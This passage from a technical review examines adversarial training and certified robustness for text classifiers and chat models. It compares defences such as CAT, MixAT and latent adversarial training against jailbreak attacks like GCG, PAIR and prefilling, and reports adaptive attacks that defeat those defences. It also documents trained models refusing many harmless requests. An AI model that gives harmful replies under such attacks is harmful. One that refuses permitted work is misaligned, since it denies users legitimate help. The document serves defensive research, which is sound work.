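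These gains are statistically significant but small, and the test measures variation between prompts, not between repeated training runs. The strongest version of the combined training provides the best evidence that robustness mattered. Its reward model had a higher loss on unaltered text than the ordinary one, yet the judge preferred the chatbot trained with it.

### Does a larger classifier gain more?

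Without training to resist attacks, larger models are not reliably harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers from the Pythia family (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and the Qwen2.5 family (up to 14 billion). Their main attack, GCG, added ten tokens to the end of each text and improved them with a gradient-guided search similar to HotFlip's.

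On IMDB, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Tamber and colleagues also found no clear pattern in three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and inserted sentences worked better against larger models.

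Howe and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers on texts altered by GCG, using 1,000 examples per round. Larger models gained more robustness from each example and often generalized better to a different kind of attack. But each example takes more computation in a larger model, and smaller models gained more robustness for the same computation. Because the training used real tokens, these results don't show whether size also helps protection carry over from embedding-space training to altered text.

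For spam detection, Howe and colleagues also plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the computation used for adversarial training would only double the computation the attacker needs.

The curves moved in the defender's favour as models grew, so attacking a sufficiently large model might eventually take more computation than defending it. This extrapolates beyond the tested models and assumes that attackers keep using the same search methods.

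## Does embedding-space training protect large language models?

Attackers usually want a chat model to give a particular harmful reply, and researchers call an input that produces one a jailbreak. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests during fine-tuning and trains the model to refuse the requests despite the perturbations.

The perturbations used in embedding-space training are usually too small to turn one token into another, so any protection against real jailbreaks has to extend beyond the region that the training covered.

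### Teaching a model to refuse under attack

Xhonneux and colleagues call their main method CAT. Each harmful request $X$ in its training data comes with a harmful reply $\hat y$ and a safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Ten gradient steps find the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful reply most likely within the budget. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the model then minimizes

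$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid X+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid X+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u \mid X_u)\big]$$

The term with $y$ falls as the refusal becomes more likely under perturbation, and the term with $\hat y$ falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations, seven for every harmful request. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

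Suppose the perturbed model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful reply a probability of 0.05. The first two terms are then 1.61 and −3.00. The first can't go below zero, but the second can fall without limit as the harmful reply's probability approaches zero. In early runs this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs beyond which lowering a term further barely reduces the total loss.

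Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version $f_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid X+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid X)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y\mid X)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. The odds of the refusal against the harmful reply should then be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as high under attack as they were in the original model without one. The loss is 4 when $h$ is 0 and 9 when $h$ is 5, so the model gains nothing by overshooting. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would push $h$ away from the target.)

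### What the training costs

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, was the main alternative at the time. It trains on harmful requests altered with GCG, the gradient-guided token search that Howe and colleagues used against classifiers. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,567.8 seconds for one R2D2 update on a single graphics card and 3.2 seconds for one CAT update, a ratio of 490. But R2D2 used batches of 256 examples and CAT used batches of 64, so the ratio per example is about 122.

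The difference in actual training runs seems to be smaller still. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on combining altered text with embedding perturbations, lists 16 hours on eight cards for R2D2 and 6 hours 40 minutes on two cards for CAT, or 128 card-hours against 13. Embedding-space training clearly took less compute, but by a factor of about ten rather than hundreds. At 1,567.8 seconds each, R2D2's 2,000 updates would have taken 871 hours on one card, so the real run probably didn't compute a new attack for every update. CAT also took far longer than the 42 minutes implied by its measured update time.

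### The first results

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage success rates of two text attacks before and after CAT.

| Model | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 |

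CAT worked well against GCG but poorly against PAIR, which rewords the whole request. CAPO reduced the success rates of both attacks to zero on Phi-3-Mini. The paper describes this model as 100% robust to all the attacks tried, but its appendix reports a 17.5% success rate for another attack, ICL.

The comparison between CAT and R2D2 is doubtful. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 4 of 40 requests (10%) after CAT and 16 (40%) after R2D2. Their appendix, however, gives 60% for R2D2 and labels the model with the 10% rate as CAPO, not CAT. *MixAT* tested the released models on 40 HarmBench requests and found the reverse order, with PAIR succeeding on 42.5% against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2.

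There is better evidence that the perturbations themselves matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request. When they added perturbations found in one gradient step, it fell by 62.5 points. They did not report a run with random noise, so this test doesn't show whether the direction of the perturbation matters.

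They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding-space attack and its loss under GCG, and suggested that the embedding-space attack, which takes less compute, could stand in for GCG. All the models in this comparison were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. They didn't report how many there were, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 fits four. With four points, the p-value equals one minus the correlation, so 0.0075 implies a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. Five points would have given a p-value of about 0.001. Four versions of one small model are little evidence about other models, or about attacks such as PAIR.

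### Models that refuse harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would score as perfectly safe on these measures, so researchers also have to test whether it is still useful. Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier researchers had used this template when measuring safety but wrongly left it out when measuring usefulness. A model could therefore refuse most requests in a chat and still score well on multiple-choice questions.

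Zephyr trained with R2D2 had this problem. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same commanding style as the harmful requests in the training data. The original Zephyr answered all 40, but the R2D2 version answered only 17. It would tell a story if asked politely, so it had partly learned to refuse the commanding style. The same weakness let some harmful requests through. When worded politely, they succeeded 12.5% of the time against R2D2, compared with 52.5% against the original Zephyr and 0% against CAT.

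CAT caused unnecessary refusals too. Phi-3-Mini answered 39 of the 40 harmless requests before CAT and 26 after it. On 5,700 multiple-choice questions asked with the chat template, Zephyr refused 217 after CAT and 308 after R2D2, a modest difference. Xhonneux and colleagues still ran their main multiple-choice tests without the template.

The damage is greater on XSTest, a harder set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal excessive refusal. In the *MixAT* tests, the original Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, the CAT version 50.8% and the R2D2 version 33.6%. The same CAT model answered 39 of the 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues had written, so passing that smaller test is a poor guide to how often a model refuses other harmless requests.

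### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors that the model computes in its hidden layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because hidden layers represent text more abstractly. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before a perturbed layer and $g_\theta$ the part after it, the attack and the training solve

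$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big), \qquad \min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The attack lowers the loss on the harmful reply, and training lowers the loss on the safe reply under the same perturbation. In addition to the embeddings, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own budget and only at the positions of the user's request. The table gives success rates in percent against Llama-3-8B, and the rates for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

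| Attack | Released model | Refusal training | Embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Ordinary refusal training gave most of the protection, except against PAIR. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers, because there was no Llama-3 run with embedding perturbations alone. There was such a run on Llama-2, and adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness on that model. That version needed about 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2, but only 36 times fewer card-hours.

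The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. It still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, however, a released Llama-3 model trained with this method answered only 63.6% of the harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, which can miss other ways of not answering. Their harmless requests may also have been easier than those in XSTest.

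Easley and Farquhar object to the fixed distance limit because an attacker's text may produce internal vectors outside any such limit, and the vectors within it aren't guaranteed to be the ones that matter. Their method has no distance limit. It alternates between training the first third of the model's layers to find new internal representations that lead to harmful replies and training the middle third to neutralize them. They compared it with circuit breakers, the earlier defence that disrupts internal representations, but not with latent adversarial training, so the value of removing the limit is still unclear.

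### Starting from a reworded request

CAT's weakness against reworded requests suggests perturbing those requests too. The MixAT method does this by searching the set

$$\big\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\big\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains paraphrases of the harmful request $x$. On average, half the training batches start from a paraphrase and half from the plain request, and every batch then gets an embedding perturbation. The paraphrases come from an existing attack called PAP.

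An attacker needs only one attack to work, so *MixAT* also reports the percentage of requests on which at least one of seven tests got a harmful reply. If each test succeeded on a different 5% of requests, this figure would be 35%, seven times the rate of any single test. The table gives this figure and the percentage of XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Training | Zephyr: at least one success | Zephyr: harmless answered | Llama-3-8B: at least one success | Llama-3-8B: harmless answered |
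|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.8 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| R2D2 | 77.5 | 33.6 | not tested | not tested |
| CAT | 70.0 | 50.8 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 97.5 | 93.2 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG texts | 7.5 | 56.4 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

The combination works much better than either part alone. Training on paraphrases left Zephyr vulnerable to GCG, which succeeded 55% of the time, while CAT left it vulnerable to PAIR. MixAT's 15% has a margin of error of about 11 points because the test used only 40 requests, but the gap to 70% is far too large to be chance. The share also fell on the largest model tested, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, from 82.5% with CAT to 7.5% with MixAT.

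The result for latent adversarial training on Zephyr is less reliable. No trained version was publicly available, and *MixAT* reports difficulty tuning one. At least one attack succeeded against another version on 52.5% of requests, but that version's MMLU score fell to 22.9%, about what guessing would give.

The abstract of *MixAT* reports that at least one attack succeeds less than 20% of the time against the method, but this is not true for Llama-3-8B. After MixAT, that model also refused 60% of the harmless XSTest requests, more than after CAT, so its better protection may come partly from refusing more requests of all kinds. On Zephyr, MixAT did better than CAT on both attack success and harmless refusals, which is stronger evidence that the method itself helps.

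The training attacks have to be recomputed as the model changes. When the team computed them all in advance on the original model, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (The paper gives MixAT's result on Zephyr as 12.5% in its text and 15% in its main table.) Training Zephyr took four hours on two GPUs, less than CAT, but only because it used 300 updates instead of 760. Adding GCG texts multiplied the estimated cost by about eight.

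### A theory for simplified transformers

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, asked why perturbing embeddings should protect against altered text at all. They studied a transformer with one attention layer and no softmax. Its input is $N$ worked examples, each a vector with a number as its answer, followed by a question. The attacker shifts the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, while training perturbs their embeddings by up to $\epsilon$. Fu and Wang proved that the trained model's error under attack is at most

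$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. A larger training budget increases the denominator and lowers the bound, and Fu and Wang use this to explain CAT's success.

This is weaker than it sounds, because an upper bound can fall while the error stays the same. If the smallest singular value is 1 and the matrix stays fixed, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the first term. Raising it only to 0.05, the budget Fu and Wang used on real models, lowers the term by less than 0.001%. The attack in the theory also makes small continuous changes, while real attacks replace or add whole tokens.

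The bound suggested a change to the training. Singular values of 1 and 3 make the ratio $\sum\sigma_i^4/\sigma_{\min}^4$ equal to 82, while values of 2 and 2 make it 2. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on unequal singular values to CAT:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is their average. They trained six models and tested each on 100 harmful requests with six attacks. The table gives the success rates of two attacks, and usefulness, measured as the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. All figures are percentages, and arrows run from CAT to CAT with the penalty.

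| Model | GCG | PAIR | Usefulness before training | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 | 76.9 | 36.7 → 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 → 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 → 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 | 86.0 | 45.7 → 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 → 74.1 |
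| Gemma-2B | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 | 64.0 | 41.8 → 40.4 |

Fu and Wang concluded that the penalty improves the trade-off between safety and usefulness. It clearly did on Llama-2, which became much safer and lost little usefulness. But with the penalty, all six attacks succeeded more often on Vicuna, and Llama-3.1 lost a third of its remaining usefulness.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because Fu and Wang's version added the penalty to CAT and lowered the weight on the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.1. The lower weight alone would be expected to make a model more useful and easier to attack, which is what happened to Vicuna and Mistral. When they varied the penalty's strength fivefold on Vicuna and Qwen, they found no clear trend in safety or usefulness. They did not report results for CAT with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty, which would have separated the two effects.

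CAT made every model in the table less useful, and Mistral's score fell from 91% to 16%. Such a degraded model may resist attacks partly because it no longer gives good answers to anyone.

### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over the harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests that still get harmful replies may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaced the average with the worst case over all reweightings of the batch that stay close to equal weights, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In effect, request $i$ with loss $L_i$ gets the weight

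$$w_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/\tau)}$$

Losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88 if $\tau$ is 1, and 0.45 and 0.55 if $\tau$ is 10. This step, called WARDEN, doesn't change the attack, so developers can add it to CAT, CAPO or MixAT.

The results depend heavily on how the method sets $\tau$. For Mistral-7B trained with CAPO, the average success rate of four tests was 44.1% without reweighting. It rose to 53.6% with a fixed $\tau$ but fell to 20.6% when the method calculated the best value for each batch. The model still answered 38 of 40 harmless requests, one fewer than before.

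Other gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Zephyr trained with CAPO, reweighting lowered the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 19 of 40 harmless requests, down from 39. One version of the method made Llama-3-8B trained with CAT resist every attack in the test, but the model answered only 26 harmless requests, down from 40. With another version, it still answered all 40, but the attack success rate fell only from 6.3% to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against different ones.

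Zhang and colleagues tested direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR, TAP or PAP. In the *MixAT* tests, each of those last three attacks succeeded on at least 40% of requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr. Zhang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of only 5% against the same model. The choice of attacks can therefore matter far more than the reweighting.

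### Attacks that take the defence into account

PAIR and GCG search for text that works on the defended model, so they are stronger tests than a list of old jailbreaks. But they are standard methods, and nobody adjusted them to exploit weaknesses in CAT or MixAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also ran an attack that its designers called a simple adaptive attack. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini and on none after the model was trained with CAT or CAPO. However, they used the designers' published commands, so the attack was not adapted to the new defence.

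*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It criticizes the common practice of testing new defences on fixed sets of prompts that worked against older models. It also notes that people keep inventing jailbreaks that automated searches miss.

Defences that train a model's internal representations have failed such tests. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the embedding-space attack from the original evaluation of circuit breakers, and the modified attack succeeded on 100% of requests against both released models. Bailey and colleagues also bypassed leading defences of this type. Circuit breakers differ from adversarial training, and the attack requires the model's weights, but the original evaluation used the same kind of attack and made the defence look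 much safer than it was.

Embedding attacks without a budget also defeated every model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained. For a model behind a text-only service, the success rates in these papers are best read as minimums. Sampling more replies can raise them even without a better attack. When the *MixAT* team drew ten replies to each request from its Llama-3-8B model, making the sampling more random left the average success rate about the same but raised the chance of at least one harmful reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found their Llama-3 model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but some prompts still worked.

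## Can robustness to word changes be proved?

When an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. Trying every permitted text would show whether any attack can succeed, but there are usually too many to try. Ten word positions with five choices each give $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625 texts. A computer that classifies 1,000 texts per second would need 2.7 hours to check them all, and with twenty positions it would need about 3,000 years.

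In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used short film reviews and allowed at most three typing errors to keep the number of versions manageable. Each error replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, which still gave up to 1,436,026 versions of one review. A small convolutional classifier, adversarially trained with HotFlip, had 74.9% accuracy when HotFlip chose the errors, but only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues tried every version. HotFlip had missed changes as simple as "sern" for "seen".

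A model's robustness on an input is certified when there is a proof that no change from a stated set of perturbations alters its prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and for which such a proof exists.

### Carrying ranges through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that contains all its possible values. Suppose the last layer computes $2a - b$, and a positive result means "positive review". If the permitted changes keep $a$ between 0.3 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.5, the lowest possible score is $2 \times 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.1$. This is above zero, so the prediction is certified.

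If $b$ could reach 0.7, the lower bound would be −0.1 and the method couldn't certify the prediction. The prediction might still be safe, because there may be no permitted text that produces both the lowest $a$ and the highest $b$.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the embeddings of a word's permitted substitutes. For embeddings at (0.1, 0.4), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9), the ranges are 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.9. These ranges form a box that also contains points such as (0.5, 0.9), which match no word, so the proof covers more inputs than it needs to.

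The ranges then pass through the network layer by layer. For an increasing function, such as tanh, it is enough to evaluate the function at the two endpoints of the range. For a product of two uncertain numbers, the lowest and highest possible values are among the four products of their endpoints.

Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word, based on the synonym lists of Alzantot and colleagues, and let the attacker replace every word. The median IMDB review then had $10^{31}$ possible versions. Giving all synonyms the same embedding would make a model immune to these changes, but synonyms form chains, so 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

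### Training for the proof

Ordinary networks produce ranges too wide to prove anything, so Jia and colleagues trained the network to keep them narrow. Their certified training minimizes

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(x,y) + \kappa\,L_{\text{upper}}(x,y)$$

where $L_{\text{upper}}$ is the highest loss that the ranges allow and $\kappa$ sets its weight. Training starts with tiny boxes and gradually enlarges them. It also adjusts a layer that transforms the word vectors before the boxes are drawn. Without that layer, certified accuracy on the development set never exceeded 52.2%.

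The table gives percentages for 1,000 IMDB reviews. "Random substitutions" means ordinary training with four randomly altered copies of each review added.

| Training | Convolutional: under genetic search | Convolutional: certified | LSTM: under genetic search | LSTM: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Random substitutions | 35.2 | 0.3 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 | 64.7 | 63.0 |

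The worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures for each network. For the convolutional network with certified training, the figures differ by only 0.8 points. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic search took over three hours.

Certified training lowered this network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it larger didn't help. On SNLI, a simpler network's accuracy on unaltered examples fell from 83% to 79%, and its certified accuracy was 72.7%.

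Huang and colleagues limited the number of changes instead. A box around all the substitutes would include texts with every word replaced, so they used a tighter shape. If $x$ is the original text's embeddings and $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are three single-word changes, then

$$x + d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(x+3d_1)+(x+3d_2)+(x+3d_3)\big]$$

Any text with three changes is the average of three points, each of which makes one of the changes at three times its size. The number of such points grows with the number of possible single changes, not the number of combinations. The method computes the first layer's ranges from these points and uses ordinary intervals for later layers.

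The next table shows accuracy on short film reviews with up to three changes. "Worst case" comes from trying every permitted text.

| Training | Typing errors: clean | Typing errors: worst case | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 10.3 | 84.8 | 69.8 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 25.8 | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 76.5 |

Certified training helped greatly against typing errors. Against synonym swaps, it beat adversarial training by only 1.9 points in the worst case and lost 3.3 points on clean text. The synonym lists were short, giving at most 5,136 versions of a review, so adversarial training had fewer weaknesses to miss.

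These networks were shallow, and the intervals widen with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds were too loose to be usable on BERT.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network is deep in this sense even if it has only one layer, because each word adds a step. Any looseness in an early range passes into all later ones. LSTM gates make this worse by multiplying two uncertain values. If a forget gate is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the memory cell holds a value between −1 and 2, their product is between −0.6 and 1.2. But the gate and the value both depend on the same earlier words, so they may never reach those extremes together.

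*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) bounds each curve with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If the input to tanh is known to lie between two values, tanh stays above one line and below another over that range. POPQORN bounds the product of a gate and another value with two planes, which it finds by gradient descent. It then substitutes these bounds step by step, working back from the output, until it has upper and lower bounds on the score that are linear in the embeddings. It repeats the calculation with larger and smaller perturbations to find the largest radius it can certify.

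Ko and colleagues tested recurrent networks with 64 hidden units that read MNIST digits in several pieces. With four pieces, the average certified radius was 0.249, and the average perturbation found by an attack was 1.707, about seven times as large. With fourteen pieces, the figures were 0.053 and 0.928, a ratio of about 18. The smallest harmful perturbation lies between the certified radius and the perturbation found by the attack.

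The only text model they tested was a question classifier. They certified a radius for one word at a time, with all other words unchanged, and used the results to identify sensitive words. They reported no certified accuracy for whole questions.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used shapes called zonotopes to track values that vary together. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Suppose $p = 0.5 + 0.5u$ and $q = 0.4 + 0.4u$, where $u$ is one such unknown. Interval arithmetic gives $p$ a range of 0 to 1 and $q$ a range of 0 to 0.8, so $p - q$ could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1. The zonotope gives $p - q = 0.1 + 0.1u$, which is between 0 and 0.2.

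Cert-RNN certified radii 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's on one MNIST network. On an LSTM it took 2.66 minutes on average, compared with 46.78 for POPQORN. That is about 18 times faster, although Du and colleagues also describe it as 23 times faster.

In one study, adversarial training with PGD made recurrent networks only slightly more provably robust, while training with interval bounds helped much more. PGD training may still have made the networks more robust than could be proved, since a network can resist perturbations even when the ranges computed for it are too wide for a proof.

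### Self-attention

Attention multiplies uncertain values twice, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values, all of which depend on the input. The softmax between these two steps adds a further difficulty, because interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately. If two positions have scores between 0 and 1, either weight can reach $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. The bounds therefore allow both to reach 0.73 at once, even though attention weights always add up to 1.

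Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, used linear bounds for these operations too. A product can be bounded from below with a plane. If $x$ is at least $l_x$ and $y$ is at least $l_y$, then $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ can't be negative, so

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$$

If a weight $x$ is at least 0.4 and a value $y$ is at least 1, their product is at least $x + 0.4y - 0.4$. At $x = 0.6$ and $y = 2$, this lower bound is 1.0, while the true product is 1.2. The bound is a little loose, but it depends on $x$ and $y$, so later calculations can cancel some of the uncertainty.

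Shi and colleagues carry the bounds forward through the exponentials, their sum and the weighted values of each attention layer. For later parts of the network, they trace the bounds back to the nearest attention layer and from there go directly to the input, skipping the layers in between.

Later work has mostly tightened such bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improves the softmax step and tests it on small attention networks for MNIST and a transformer for sentiment. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest radius within which the prediction is safe for encoders, the kind of transformer that BERT uses to classify text. Such a certificate rules out any synonym attack within the radius, as the paper suggests, but a radius as small as the perturbation budgets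 tested on BERT-tiny contains no synonyms.

### Voting over random variants

Randomized smoothing avoids these calculations by treating the model as a black box. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words in a text with random synonyms, classifies many such variants and takes the most common label. This resembles Hauser and colleagues' defence with eight altered copies, but *SAFER* adds a guarantee.

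The guarantee rests on overlap. If an attacker changes a word, many of the random variants of the new text are also possible variants of the old one. In a simplified version with two labels, let $p$ be the share of the original text's variants that get the winning label, and let $q$ be the share of variants that the two texts have in common. At least $p - (1-q)$ of the altered text's variants must then get the same label, and the vote can't change if

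$$p - (1-q) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 random variants are labelled positive. This sample may overstate the true share, but a standard bound gives 99% confidence that the true share is at least 85.2%. If each replacement word's synonym list shares nine of its ten entries with the original word's list, one change leaves an overlap of 0.9 and four leave $0.9^4$, or 0.66. The guaranteed share after four changes is then 51%, just above the 50% needed for a certificate. With five changes it is 44%, so there is no certificate.

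The 99% means that, for each text, there is at most a 1% chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate. More samples reduce this risk but take more computation, and every prediction already requires many runs of the model. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the original classifier.

Smoothing works with large models because it needs only their outputs. Ye and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to reach a useful certified accuracy on systems such as BERT. However, large overlaps require broad synonym lists, which can connect unrelated words. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's clean accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% for it to gain some robustness. The paper proposes a rival method that reached certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

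### What the certificates cover

| Method | Changes covered | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | any number of words replaced from fixed lists | certain |
| Huang and colleagues | a limited number of synonyms or keyboard errors | certain |
| POPQORN, Cert-RNN, Shi and colleagues | any shift of the embeddings within a radius | certain |
| SAFER | words replaced from fixed lists | holds with a stated confidence |

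None of these guarantees covers inserted words, paraphrases that rearrange a sentence, or synonyms that aren't on the list. Some certificates cover more than replacement. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Yuhao Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets the user define string changes, such as word duplication, in a small programming language.

A list of allowed substitutions can also include words that change a text's meaning. Readers judged that Alzantot and colleagues' original genetic search preserved meaning poorly. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing every substitute with the original word and forbidding repeated substitutions. But if a listed substitution reverses a review's meaning, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will keep its old label and get the new review wrong.

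### A proof for a state-space classifier

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, a 2026 preprint by Omanshu Thapliyal, applies interval bounds to a linear state-space model, in which a fixed matrix $A$ multiplies the previous state and $B$ the current embedding. If every number in the embeddings can move by $\delta$, the half-widths $w_t$ of the state's ranges follow

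$$w_t = |A|\,w_{t-1} + \delta\,|B|\mathbf{1}$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ contain the absolute values of the weights and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. With a single state, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the half-width levels off at 0.01 if $A$ is 0.9. If $A$ is 1.1, it reaches 1.16 after 50 tokens and keeps growing.

Thapliyal therefore penalized the model whenever the largest row sum of $|A|$ exceeded 1. He tested this on an eight-state classifier of toxic comments. At a radius of 0.0001, the penalty raised the share of correctly classified comments that were certified from 41% to 59% (one passage gives 68%). At 0.001, a radius that reaches only a few of the closest synonyms, it raised the share from 0.3% to 25.7%.

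The half-widths can level off even when a row sum exceeds 1, so the preprint's description of a row sum below 1 as the exact threshold for certification is too strong. For example, in the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.9) and (0, 0.5), the first row sums to 1.4, but if both rows of $|B|$ sum to 1, the half-widths level off at $5.6\delta$ and $2\delta$. The preprint also reports inconsistent results for the unpenalized model, whose certified share falls to zero by 32 tokens in one passage but is 42% at 64 tokens, with no further decline, in another.

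The claim that the boxes are exact is also wrong in general, because boxes don't capture how the states vary together. A linear model can be certified without boxes. Its score is a weighted sum of the embedding numbers, so the score can change by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The same calculation certifies logistic regression on averaged embeddings, despite the preprint's claim that this can't be done.

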